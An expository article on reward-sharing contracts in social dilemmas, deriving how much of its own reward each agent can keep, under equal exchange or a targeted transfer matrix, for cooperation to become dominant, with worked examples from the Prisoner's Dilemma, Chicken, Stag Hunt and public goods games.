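# Reward sharing between self-interested agents and how much of its own reward each can keep

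## Social dilemmas and the idea of sharing rewards

A social dilemma is a situation in which the members of a group would all do better if everyone cooperated, yet each can gain by not cooperating. For example, farmers profit from routinely giving antibiotics to their animals, while resistant bacteria spread to everyone else. Users of a file-sharing network download files and upload none. One proposed remedy is reward sharing, in which the members bind themselves, before they act, to pass a fixed fraction of whatever they earn to the others, so that each has a stake in how well the others do. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), computer scientists working mainly at King's College London, asked how much of its own reward each agent can keep if cooperation is to become the best choice for all of them. An agent can be a person, a firm, a country or a computer program, so long as it makes choices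 and receives rewards that depend on them.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example is a game for two agents. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table below, the rows show the first agent's choices and the columns show the second agent's. Each cell lists the first agent's reward first.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
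| First defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) use these payoffs in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, a short version of the same work. Two rules generate the payoffs. An agent that cooperates gives 3 to the other agent, and an agent that defects takes 1 for itself.

If the second agent cooperates, the first earns 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the second agent defects, the first earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns the first agent 1 more in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning one that is best for an agent whatever the others do. The same holds for the second agent, so both defect and earn 1 each. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by deviating alone, because an agent that switched to cooperating would earn 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium,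 because either agent could earn 4 instead of 3 by defecting.

Social welfare, the sum of all agents' rewards, is 6 when both agents cooperate, 4 when one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 but raises the total by 2. Two agents who each reason correctly about their own interests therefore don't cooperate, and they end up with the smallest total in the table.

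The dominance argument predicts behaviour better for agents that maximise a score than for people. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models from 2024 and 2025 four one-shot dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs, and told each model to maximise its own points. Five of the six almost always defected. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the fourth. By contrast, *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) cites a large body of experiments in which people tend to cooperate in such games, even though the standard analysis rules it out.

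### What makes a game a social dilemma

Many games have something of this structure, and writers have drawn the boundary in different places. Willis and colleagues call a game a social dilemma if three conditions hold for every agent:

1. Social welfare is higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects, whatever the others do.
2. The agent may earn more for itself by defecting.
3. The agent prefers the outcome in which everyone cooperates to the outcome in which everyone defects.

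Social dilemmas can be strict or partial. In a strict social dilemma, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the others do. In a partial one, a player does better by defecting against at least one combination of the others' choices, but may not against the rest. Chicken and Stag Hunt are both partial. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and swerving counts as cooperation. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can either bring down a stag together or each hunt smaller game alone.

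| Choices | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 4, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, an agent does better to defect against a cooperator, earning 4 instead of 3, but to cooperate with a defector, earning 1 instead of 0. In Stag Hunt, an agent does better to match the other's action, earning 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Neither game therefore has a dominant action. Chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria, in each of which one agent defects and the other cooperates. Stag Hunt also has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

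An older definition, still in common use, relies on four payoffs in a symmetric game between two agents. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation payoff of a lone defector, S the "sucker's" payoff of a lone cooperator and P the punishment for mutual defection. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* characterises the Prisoner's Dilemma by the order T > R > P > S and Stag Hunt by R > T > P > S. The version of the definition in *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires R to exceed both P and S, and 2R to exceed T + S. It also requires a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both.

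For games of this kind, the conditions of Willis and colleagues are the same list plus one requirement, T + S > 2P. The pair must earn more in total when one agent cooperates than when neither does. The Prisoner's Dilemma above meets this requirement, since T + S is 4 and 2P is 2. If the payoff for mutual defection rises from 1 to 2, the game still satisfies the older definition but not the newer one, because the total is 4 whether one agent cooperates or neither does. The requirement matters for reward sharing because a stake in the group's total gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if cooperating makes the total larger.

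The third condition is redundant when all agents are in the same position, because if the total reward rises with every additional cooperator, each agent's equal share must end up higher too. When agents are unequal, the condition excludes games in which a few of them would capture the whole gain from cooperation.

Which games count as social dilemmas also depends on how welfare is measured. Willis and colleagues consider the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a society should be judged by its worst-off member. If welfare is the smallest reward instead of the sum, Chicken remains a partial dilemma, but the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt no longer count as dilemmas, because cooperating with a defector rather than defecting too lowers the smallest reward from 1 to 0.

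### Reward exchange

In a village with open access to a forest, each villager profits from every tree he or she fells, but the forest regrows at a limited rate, and if everyone fells freely there will soon be little left. Willis and colleagues imagine that the villagers sign a contract to share a proportion of the wood they each harvest equally among the others. Overharvesting then becomes less attractive, because the villager keeps only part of the proceeds and because the damage to the forest reduces what he or she will receive from everyone else's future harvests.

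The general name for such an arrangement is reward transfer: a binding commitment, made before play, to pass fixed fractions of one's future reward to named others. Reward exchange is the special case in which every agent keeps the same fraction and splits the rest equally among the others. Write n for the number of agents and s for the fraction that each keeps, the self-interest parameter. After the exchange, agent i receives

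r′ᵢ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards),

where rᵢ is what agent i earned in the game itself. Losses pass between the agents in the same way as gains.

In an invented example, five villagers share a forest, and felling one extra tree gives the villager who fells it 1 but reduces the other four's harvests by a total of 3 through lost growth. If everyone keeps 60 percent of their own harvest, each villager receives 10 percent of each neighbour's. A villager who fells the extra tree then gains 0.6 and loses 0.3 in receipts from the others, so it is still worth felling. If everyone keeps 40 percent, each villager receives 15 percent of each neighbour's harvest. Felling the tree then gains 0.4 and loses 0.45, so the villager leaves it standing. A sharing contract therefore protects the forest only if the fraction each villager keeps is low enough for the situation.

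When s = 1, the agents share no rewards and the game is unchanged. When s = 1/n, each agent receives the average of all rewards, which is known as team reward. For two agents, this means s = 1/2, which has the following effect on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Choices | Before exchange | After exchange, s = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
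| First defects, second cooperates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With an even split, a lone cooperator earns 0 in the game but receives half of the defector's 4. Against a cooperator, an agent now gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore the dominant action for both agents. This game needs less sharing than an even split, since cooperation is dominant whenever each agent keeps a fraction s below 3/4 of its own reward.

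Exchanging rewards leaves the sum in each row unchanged. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) impose the same restriction, which they call budget balance, in *D3C*, a method by which learning agents adjust how much they mix their rewards with those of others. The scheme may not tax the agents, destroy payments or create rewards. Because reward exchange only changes who receives what in each outcome, the total can increase only if the agents choose differently.

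### What the mechanism needs

The agents need a common currency that all of them value equally. This is a strong requirement, because many things that agents care about lose value when they change hands. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item that is worth more to its owner than to anyone else because the owner is emotionally attached to it. The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a rough idea of how much value can be lost in transfer before reward sharing stops working. At s = 1/2, defecting raises an agent's own reward by 1, of which it keeps 0.5, but the agent forgoes half of the 3 that cooperating would have given the other agent. If rewards lose more than two thirds of their value in transfer, that forgone share is worth less than 0.5, and the agent does better by defecting.

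Reward sharing also requires somebody to observe what each agent earned. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) stress in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that this is rarely possible outside simulations. A reward is a private signal of how good an experience was, and self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. In the paper, each agent instead learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees others do. Such agents learned to cooperate in three simulated dilemmas without access to anyone else's reward. This estimate is enough for an agent that merely takes an interest in how others are doing. It seems less promising for a contract, because payer and recipient must agree on a figure, and an agent that reports its own earnings has a reason to understate them. Reward exchange looks most practical where the rewards are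 already recorded, as with money or a weighed catch.

Finally, the agreement has to be binding, whether through courts, self-executing computer code or some other means. A lone defector that has just earned 4 would rather not hand over 2 of it, and if its partner foresees a refusal, the two agents again face the payoffs in the original table.

Agents that share rewards only have to agree in advance on how much to share. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, suggest that fishing nations could exchange a proportion of their fishing profits, which would weaken each country's incentive to overfish and give all of them an interest in healthy seas. A treaty to do this would not have to specify how any fleet should fish.

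### Altruism, subsidies and contracts about actions

Reward exchange resembles altruism, and the two can be hard to distinguish mathematically. Apt and Schäfer model an altruistic agent by adding a multiple α of social welfare to its own payoff, and relate this to political scientist Robert Axelrod's advice to "teach people to care about the welfare of others". With α = 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent values mutual cooperation at 3 + 6 = 9 and lone defection at 4 + 4 = 8, so it no longer wants to exploit a cooperator. Facing a defector, it values cooperating at 4 and defecting at 3. It therefore always cooperates, as it would under reward exchange at s = 1/2.

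Altruism of this kind changes an agent's preferences, so the 9 is how much the agent values the outcome, while the reward it receives is still 3. Reward exchange leaves preferences unchanged. Each agent still cares only about its own income, but the contract changes what that income depends on. If one of the two agents defects anyway, for instance by mistake, an altruistic cooperator receives 0, while a cooperator with a contract receives 2. Willis and colleagues add that a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt altruistic preferences, whereas it could voluntarily agree to a transfer that leaves it better off.

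An outside party could also pay the agents to cooperate. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study a sponsor that cannot change the rules of a game or fine anyone, but can credibly promise extra payments that depend on what the agents do. They prove that the least the sponsor must pay to make a chosen outcome dominant is the sum, over all agents, of the most that each could gain by deviating from it alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent could gain 1 by deviating from mutual cooperation, so the sponsor has to pay 2 in total. The two agents then earn 8 together, 6 from the game and 2 from the sponsor. Some outcomes cost the sponsor nothing, because promising to pay in situations that never arise can be enough. This works only for outcomes that are already Nash equilibria, which mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not. Reward exchange leads the agents to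 the same choices without a sponsor or added reward.

Agents can also write contracts about actions, most directly by committing to take certain ones. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) points out a weakness of such commitments, using a simulated game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. No agent would commit to cleaning, since the others would eat the apples and the cleaner would get nothing. The paper instead proposes contracts that leave every agent free to act as it likes but attach payments to actions. In its Prisoner's Dilemma example, both agents get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5. A lone defector and a lone cooperator then both end up with −1.5, which makes cooperation the dominant strategy.

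Reward exchange at s = 1/2 would turn that game into the same table, since half of 0 plus half of −3 is also −1.5. The fine of 1.5 requires a definition of defection and a way to establish who defected. This is easy in a game with two actions but much harder in a fishery or a long simulation, where a complete contract might have to list payments for every combination of actions in every situation. Reward exchange requires only the rewards, but it is less precise. A contract about actions can pay a set amount for each stretch of river cleaned, while a share in the others' apples rewards the cleaner only to the extent that more apples grow and somebody picks them.

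## How much each agent can keep when all share equally

The five villagers in the forest example felled the extra tree when each kept 60 percent of the harvest and left it standing when each kept 40 percent. They would switch at 3/7, or about 43 percent. A short calculation gives this limit, and the same calculation finds the limit for any game in which agents choose between cooperating and defecting and share their rewards equally.

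### Deriving the threshold

One of n agents chooses whether to cooperate while the others' choices stay fixed. Let g be the reward it gives up by cooperating, and let L be the amount by which its cooperation raises the others' total reward. For a villager, cooperating means leaving the tree alone, so g is 1 and L is 3.

Under reward exchange the agent keeps only a fraction s of its own reward, so cooperating costs it s × g. It also receives a fraction (1 − s)/(n − 1) of every other agent's reward, and therefore collects that fraction of L. It does better by cooperating when

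(1 − s)/(n − 1) × L > s × g.

Multiplying both sides by n − 1 and collecting the terms that contain s gives

s < L / (L + (n − 1)g).

For the villagers this is 3/(3 + 4 × 1) = 3/7. The split of the 3 among the four neighbours doesn't matter, because each villager holds the same stake in all of them.

In most games, g and L depend on what the other agents do. Cooperation is dominant only if it is best against every combination of the others' choices, so each combination puts its own limit on s. The lowest limit, across all combinations and all agents, is the symmetrical self-interest level, s*. If g is zero or negative for a combination, the agent loses nothing by cooperating, and that combination sets no limit as long as the others gain from the agent's cooperation.

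### The three two-agent games

The table applies the formula to the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, using the payoffs given earlier. A negative cost means cooperating gives an agent more reward than defecting, even without sharing.

| Game | The other agent | Cost of cooperating (g) | Gain to the other (L) | Limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperates | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
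| Prisoner's Dilemma | defects | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Chicken | cooperates | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Chicken | defects | −1 | 4 | none |
| Stag Hunt | cooperates | −1 | 4 | none |
| Stag Hunt | defects | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two cases are equally hard and s* is 3/4. In Chicken, the limit comes from the temptation to drive straight at someone who will swerve, which gains the driver 1 and costs the other driver 2. In Stag Hunt, the contract must make hunting the stag worthwhile even if the partner has left to hunt smaller game. The gains and costs happen to be the same in these two situations, so s* is 2/3 in both games.

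At s* itself, agents are only indifferent in the hardest case. These are the rewards after an exchange at exactly that level:

| Choices | Prisoner's Dilemma, s = 3/4 | Chicken, s = 2/3 | Stag Hunt, s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 3, 1 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

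In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent now receives 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, regardless of its own action. Neither has a reason to prefer cooperating or defecting, so all four outcomes are Nash equilibria, including mutual defection. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium in Stag Hunt, and in Chicken, one driver swerving while the other does not is still an equilibrium.

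For a contract to work, s has to be somewhat below s*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating beats defecting by 0.04 at s = 0.74 and by 1 at s = 0.5. Agents who have only estimated the payoffs would want a fair margin. If cooperation gave the other agent 2.5 instead of 3, for example, the limit would be 0.71, and a contract at 0.74 would fail.

### One hard case can bind everyone

The number of limits to check grows quickly with the number of agents. Each of n agents faces 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the others' choices, which gives 12 limits for three agents and 5,120 for ten.

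Willis and colleagues report an s* of 0.364 for a three-agent game with deliberately irregular payoffs. In seven of the 12 cases, the agent gains nothing by defecting. The other five give limits of 0.867, 0.714, 0.538, 0.444 and 0.364. The lowest, which is s*, arises when the second agent cooperates and the third defects. The first agent then earns 1 by cooperating and 8 by defecting, while its cooperation raises the others' total from 10 to 18. With g = 7 and L = 8, the limit is 8/(8 + 2 × 7), or 0.364.

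All three agents therefore have to give up almost two thirds of their rewards because one of them would be strongly tempted in one situation. That situation would not arise if the third agent cooperated, as the contract is meant to ensure. If each agent could count on the others to cooperate, each could keep any fraction below 0.444. They must keep less because cooperation has to be the best choice whatever the others do, and because everyone has to keep the same fraction.

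### Contributing to a public good

In a public goods game, each of n players has $1 and may put any part of it into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of k, which is greater than 1 but less than n, and then pays out equally to all n players, whether or not they contributed.

A player who contributes the dollar gets k/n of it back, so the cost g is 1 − k/n. The others receive (n − 1)k/n between them, which is L. When these go into the formula, the factor n − 1 cancels and the condition becomes

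s < k/n.

The same result follows more quickly from comparing a dollar held back with a dollar contributed. A player who holds back a dollar keeps a fraction s of it after rewards are shared. A dollar put in the fund pays every player k/n, and the player still has k/n after sharing because it receives as much as it gives away. Neither amount depends on what the others contribute, so contributing everything is dominant whenever s is below k/n.

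Researchers who run public goods experiments call this number the marginal per capita return. It is what a player gets back from each unit it contributes, and it equals k/n. Shank, Kashima and colleagues (2015), in *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, give an example in which two players have 100 points each and k is 1.6, so the marginal per capita return is 0.8. Both end up with 160 if both contribute and 100 if neither does, while a lone contributor gets 80 and the free-rider 180. If each player kept 80 percent of its reward and gave the rest to the other, the free-rider would end up with 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 80 = 160, the same as if it had contributed.

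Agents can often cooperate to different degrees, and then there can be more than one threshold. Willis and colleagues describe a public goods game in which contributions grow by a factor k₁ up to a certain amount and by a smaller factor k₂ beyond it. Players contribute nothing if s is above k₁/n, contribute up to that amount if s is between k₂/n and k₁/n, and contribute everything if s is below k₂/n.

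Suppose four players have $1 each, and the factor is 3 for the first 50 cents and 2 for the rest. If they keep more than 3/4 of their rewards, nobody contributes and the group ends up with $4. If they keep between 1/2 and 3/4, each contributes 50 cents and the group ends up with $8. If they keep less than 1/2, each contributes the whole dollar and the group ends up with $10. Measured against full contribution, s* is 1/2. But keeping up to 3/4 still gets the group two thirds of the possible gain, so players might reasonably keep that much if sharing is costly or unpopular.

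### Why an equal split always works

Some games need a great deal of sharing, but no social dilemma, as Willis and colleagues define it, needs more than an equal split. Under team reward (s = 1/n), every agent receives the average of all rewards, so it can increase its own income only by increasing the total. By the first condition of their definition, cooperating increases the total whatever the others choose. Cooperation is therefore dominant for everyone. The proof depends on measuring welfare as the sum of rewards, because the agents are dividing that sum.

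The limit s* = L/(L + (n − 1)g) is always greater than 1/n, because cooperation raises the total reward and L is therefore greater than g. If cooperating in a two-agent game lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by only 1.1, each can still keep up to 52 percent of its own reward.

However, an agent that keeps less than 1/n has a bigger stake in each of the others than in itself, which can lead it to defect in games where cooperating sometimes benefits the agent and slightly harms someone else. If cooperating raises the agent's reward by 3 and lowers its partner's by 1, the total rises by 2, but at s = 0.1 the agent gains 0.3 and loses 0.9, so it would rather defect. The guarantee covers values of s from 1/n up to s*. The lower limit doesn't matter in the three two-agent games above, because cooperating always benefits the other agent.

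### What leaves the threshold unchanged

Adding the same amount to every reward, such as a guaranteed basic income, doesn't affect s* because the formula uses only differences between rewards. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't affect it either, because g and L change by the same factor, so a group can calculate s* in dollars or in cents.

Rescaling only one agent's rewards changes the threshold. If the first agent's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma double, it gives up 2 by cooperating and still gives the second agent 3, so its limit falls from 3/4 to 3/5. The second agent now gives up 1 to give the first agent 6, so its limit rises to 6/7. Since both must keep the same fraction, s* is the lower limit, 3/5. This is another reason the agents need a common currency, since they could not agree on the threshold without one.

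Playing the game several times doesn't change s* if everyone knows which round is the last, so agents must share as much to cooperate over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma as over one. Willis and colleagues show this by backward induction, reasoning from the last round to the first. In the last round, agents have no later rounds to influence, so they choose as they would in a single game and cooperate only if s is low enough for that game. In the round before, they know their choices won't affect the last round, so the same reasoning applies, and so on back to the first round.

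This result is slightly weaker than dominance in the single game, because a partner could in principle plan to defect in the second round only if the first agent cooperated in the first. At s = 0.7, the first agent would then gain 0.2 by cooperating in the first round but lose 1.8 in the second. Backward induction rules out such a plan, because the partner would do better by cooperating in the final round. When there is no known last round, agents can support cooperation by rewarding and punishing each other, so less sharing might be enough, although many uncooperative equilibria also exist.

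### Larger groups

To extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to n agents, Willis and colleagues let every agent play against every other, choosing one action for all its games, and average the results. Write c for the benefit that a cooperator gives and d for what a defector gains. A cooperator still gives up d, and the others still gain c between them, or c/(n − 1) each. The threshold is then

s* = c / (c + d(n − 1)).

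In the hardest case for Chicken and Stag Hunt, an agent still loses d, but the others gain c − d, so s* = (c − d)/(c + d(n − 2)). The values below use c = 3 and d = 1.

| Number of agents | Equal split (1/n) | s*, Prisoner's Dilemma | Share passed to each other agent at that level | s*, Chicken and Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
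| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.0098 | 0.020 |

Two agents can each keep almost three quarters of their rewards, but a hundred can each keep less than 3 percent, because a cooperator in a larger group recovers a smaller part of the benefit it creates. Even if all the others gave away everything they earned, each agent would receive only 1/(n − 1) of it. If ten agents kept 3/4 of their rewards, as two can, each would lose 0.75 by cooperating and get back about 0.08. The amount an agent gets back shrinks towards zero as the group grows, so it will cooperate only if its own loss, s × d, shrinks as well.

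A low s* does not reduce the agents' income if they all cooperate. Each of a hundred agents receives 3, just as each of two would. With a hundred, though, nearly all of that 3 comes from the other agents' earnings, so any loss or error in the transfers affects almost all of the group's income.

The same thresholds hold if each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, who then gets the full 3. Under equal sharing, the agent still receives only a small share of that neighbour's reward, and its other shares come from agents its choice doesn't affect. Letting agents choose whom they share with can avoid this waste.

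### Own weight relative to one other agent's

In a large group, the fraction of its own reward that an agent keeps can make it seem more selfless than it is. An agent in the group of a hundred keeps 2.9 percent of its own reward but receives only 0.98 percent of each other agent's, so its stake in its own reward is three times its stake in any other individual's. With an equal split, the ratio would be one to one. The ratio is also three to one in the groups of two, three and ten, because at the threshold it always equals L/g, the benefit that cooperation gives the others divided by what the cooperator gives up, regardless of the number of agents.

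Willis and colleagues used this ratio to choose the levels of s for their simulations, because their agents typically choose between taking a benefit and leaving it for someone else. An agent with a ratio of three to one will leave an apple on the tree if doing so is worth more than three apples to the others. The ratio depends on the size of the group as well as on s. An s of 0.25 gives a ratio of three to one among ten agents, but with two agents it means that each cares three times as much about the other as about itself.

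### When the benefit grows with the group

So far, a cooperator in a large group has created no more benefit than one in a small group. With many public goods it creates more, as when a lighthouse serves an extra ship without giving less light to the others. In a public goods game, s* is k/n, so the effect of enlarging the group depends on whether k changes too. As Shank and colleagues point out, an experimenter who enlarges the group can hold constant either the multiplier k or the return to each player k/n, but not both. If k is constant, s* falls towards zero as the group grows. It doesn't change if k/n is constant, although the ratio L/g rises because each contribution benefits more people.

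Two sets of experiments with people varied group size in both ways. Shank and colleagues had 390 participants play repeated public goods games in groups of two or five. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2015) ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating cost 10 cents and gave the others 30 cents in total, and a one-shot public goods game with a fixed return of 0.5. The participants did not share their rewards, so the results can show whether these measures track how readily people cooperate, but not whether a sharing contract would work. The thresholds and ratios below follow from the games' payoffs.

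| Game | Group size | s* | Ratio L/g | Cooperation in the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shank and colleagues, k = 1.2 | 2 → 5 | 0.60 → 0.24 | 1.5 → 1.3 | lower |
| Shank and colleagues, k = 1.6 | 2 → 5 | 0.80 → 0.32 | 4 → 1.9 | lower |
| Shank and colleagues, k/n = 0.6 | 2 → 5 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 1.5 → 6 | higher |
| Shank and colleagues, k/n = 0.8 | 2 → 5 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 4 → 16 | about the same |
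| Barcelo and Capraro, Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 → 11 | 0.75 → 0.23 | 3 → 3 | lower |
| Barcelo and Capraro, public goods | 4 → 40 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 3 → 39 | higher |

People cooperated less in every comparison where s* fell. Where s* stayed the same and the ratio rose, they cooperated more in two cases and about as much in the third. Neither number accounts for the whole pattern. Barcelo and Capraro's Prisoner's Dilemma is no harder with eleven players than with two according to the ratio, but people cooperated less with eleven. Their public goods game is as difficult for forty players as for four according to s*, but people contributed more in the larger group. A plausible reason is that the larger group had more to gain. If everyone contributes their 10 cents, each player gets 20 cents in a group of four and $2 in a group of forty. People evidently notice a larger common gain, even though it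 doesn't change s* as long as a player's own return from contributing stays the same.

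## Sharing only with those whose actions matter

Under reward exchange, each agent gives every other agent the same fraction of its reward, including agents whose actions don't affect it. If agents can choose how much to give each of the others, they can give only to those whose cooperation they depend on and keep more for themselves.

### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix is a table that records such an agreement. The entry in row i and column j, written tᵢⱼ, is the fraction of agent i's reward that goes to agent j. The diagonal entries, tᵢᵢ, are the fractions that the agents keep. No entry is negative, and each row adds up to one because an agent has to account for all of its reward. Column j lists the fractions that agent j receives, so after the transfers it has

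r′ⱼ = t₁ⱼ × r₁ + t₂ⱼ × r₂ + … + tₙⱼ × rₙ.

Columns don't have to add up to one. If an agent's column adds up to more than one, the fractions it receives from the others total more than the fraction it gives away. Reward exchange is the matrix with s in every diagonal cell and (1 − s)/(n − 1) in every other cell.

Many matrices can make cooperation dominant for everyone. Willis and colleagues look for one where the agent that keeps the smallest share of its own reward keeps as much as possible. That share is the general self-interest level, g*. It is never lower than s*, because reward exchange is one of the available matrices.

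Like s*, g* is a limit at which at least one agent is indifferent in its hardest case. Moving every entry slightly towards 1/n makes cooperation strictly better, because an agent always gains by cooperating under an equal split.

With only two agents, g* and s* are equal. If both keep at least a fraction m of their own reward, each receives at most 1 − m of the other's, so m has to satisfy the same condition as s. Choosing whom to share with can help only when there are at least three agents.

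### Two games with three players

Willis and colleagues extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to three players in two ways. In both games, a defector takes 1 for itself. In the first, a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the other two players. In the second, the players form a ring and a cooperator gives 3 to the next player.

A cooperator gives up 1 and raises the others' total by 3 in both games, so s* is 3/(3 + 2 × 1) = 3/5 in both. In the first game, g* is also 3/5, and reward exchange is one of the best matrices:

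| Helping both others | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From player 1 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| From player 2 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| From player 3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

In the ring, g* is 3/4:

| Helping the next player | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From player 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| From player 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| From player 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

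In the ring, player 1 gives up a reward of 1 by cooperating, of which it would have kept 0.75. Its cooperation adds 3 to player 2's reward, and the first column shows that player 1 receives a quarter of that, which is also 0.75. Player 1 is therefore indifferent between cooperating and not, whatever the others do, and it will cooperate if everyone keeps slightly less than 3/4. Each player shares its reward with the player whose cooperation benefits it, so player 2 shares with player 1.

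If the players in the ring each kept 3/4 of their own reward under reward exchange, each would pass 1/8 to each of the others. Player 1 would then get back only 0.375 of the 3 it gave player 2, and would defect. It would also receive 1/8 of player 3's reward, but this gives it no reason to cooperate, because its actions don't affect player 3's reward.

In the first game, redirecting payments doesn't help. Cooperation adds 1.5 to the reward of each of the other players, so a given fraction of one player's reward is as good an incentive as the same fraction of the other's. If all three keep a fraction x, each gives away 1 − x, so on average each receives fractions adding up to 1 − x. These are worth 1.5 × (1 − x) to a cooperator and have to make up for the x it loses by cooperating, so x can't be higher than 3/5. The players can divide the payments differently, for instance by each giving 2/5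 to a single other player, as long as everybody receives 2/5 in total.

### Largest effect and average effect

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for games in which all players are in the same position and a cooperator always gives up the same amount g. Let M be the most that a player's cooperation adds to the reward of any single other player. The best arrangement gives each player a stake in the rewards it affects most, so

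g* = M / (M + g).

The formula for s* has the same form: s* = A/(A + g), where A = L/(n − 1) is the average benefit to each of the other players. Equal sharing gives a player the same stake in everyone, so its incentive depends on its average effect on them. Targeted payments can use its largest effect instead. In the ring, player 1's cooperation adds 3 to one reward and nothing to the other, so M is 3 and A is 1.5. If it instead added 1.5 to each, M and A would both be 1.5 and targeting would gain nothing.

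### Finding the best matrix

Games with irregular payoffs require a search. Willis and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity when the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns here are the n² entries of the matrix and one extra number, z. The program makes z as large as possible while satisfying four kinds of constraint:

1. Every agent keeps at least z, so tᵢᵢ ≥ z.
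2. Every entry is between 0 and 1.
3. Every row adds up to one.
4. No agent gains by defecting. For each agent i and each combination of the others' choices, t₁ᵢ × Δ₁ + t₂ᵢ × Δ₂ + … + tₙᵢ × Δₙ ≥ 0, where Δₖ is the change in agent k's reward when agent i cooperates instead of defecting.

To maximise the smallest diagonal entry, the program requires every diagonal entry to be at least z and makes z as large as possible. The largest possible z is g*. The variable z is necessary because the program's objective must be a weighted sum of its variables, and the smallest of several numbers isn't one.

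The incentive constraints are by far the most numerous. Each of the n agents has one for every combination of the others' choices, which makes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ in total. Many may be redundant, as in the three-player ring, where the constraint on player 1 is 3 × t₂₁ − t₁₁ ≥ 0 in all four combinations, so the 12 constraints reduce to three.

Willis and colleagues timed the program on an ordinary laptop, using a game with unequal players. It took 0.02 seconds with 8 players and 1,024 incentive constraints, and about 86 seconds with 17 players and more than 1.1 million constraints. Each additional player made it take two to three times as long. At that rate, a game with 30 players would take months. Any method that starts from the full table of payoffs would have trouble with a game of this size, because the table contains about 30 billion numbers.

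Larger groups therefore need a shortcut. When all agents are in the same position, every row of the matrix can have the same entries in a shifted order, so only one row has to be found. For Markov games, which are played over many steps in a changing environment, Willis and colleagues suggest setting a separate fraction for payments between each pair of agent types when there are a few types. Nobody can write out the payoff table of such a game, and Willis and colleagues leave a method for estimating g* in these games to future work.

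### The irregular game again

In the three-player game with irregular payoffs, s* was 0.364 because player 1 would be strongly tempted in one situation. The linear program gives a g* of 0.487, so all three players can keep almost half of their rewards instead of just over a third.

This figure can be worked out by hand from how rewards would change if player 2 or player 3 defected while everyone else cooperated. By defecting, player 2 would raise its own reward from 6 to 9 and lower player 1's from 9 to 2, without affecting player 3. To have no incentive to defect, player 2 must receive a fraction of player 1's reward that is at least 3/7 of the fraction it keeps of its own. Player 3 would gain 5 by defecting and reduce player 1's reward by 8, without affecting player 2, so the corresponding ratio for player 3 is at least 5/8. If every player keeps a fraction z of its own reward, player 1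 must divide its reward into z for itself, 3z/7 for player 2 and 5z/8 for player 3. These fractions add up to one when z is 0.487.

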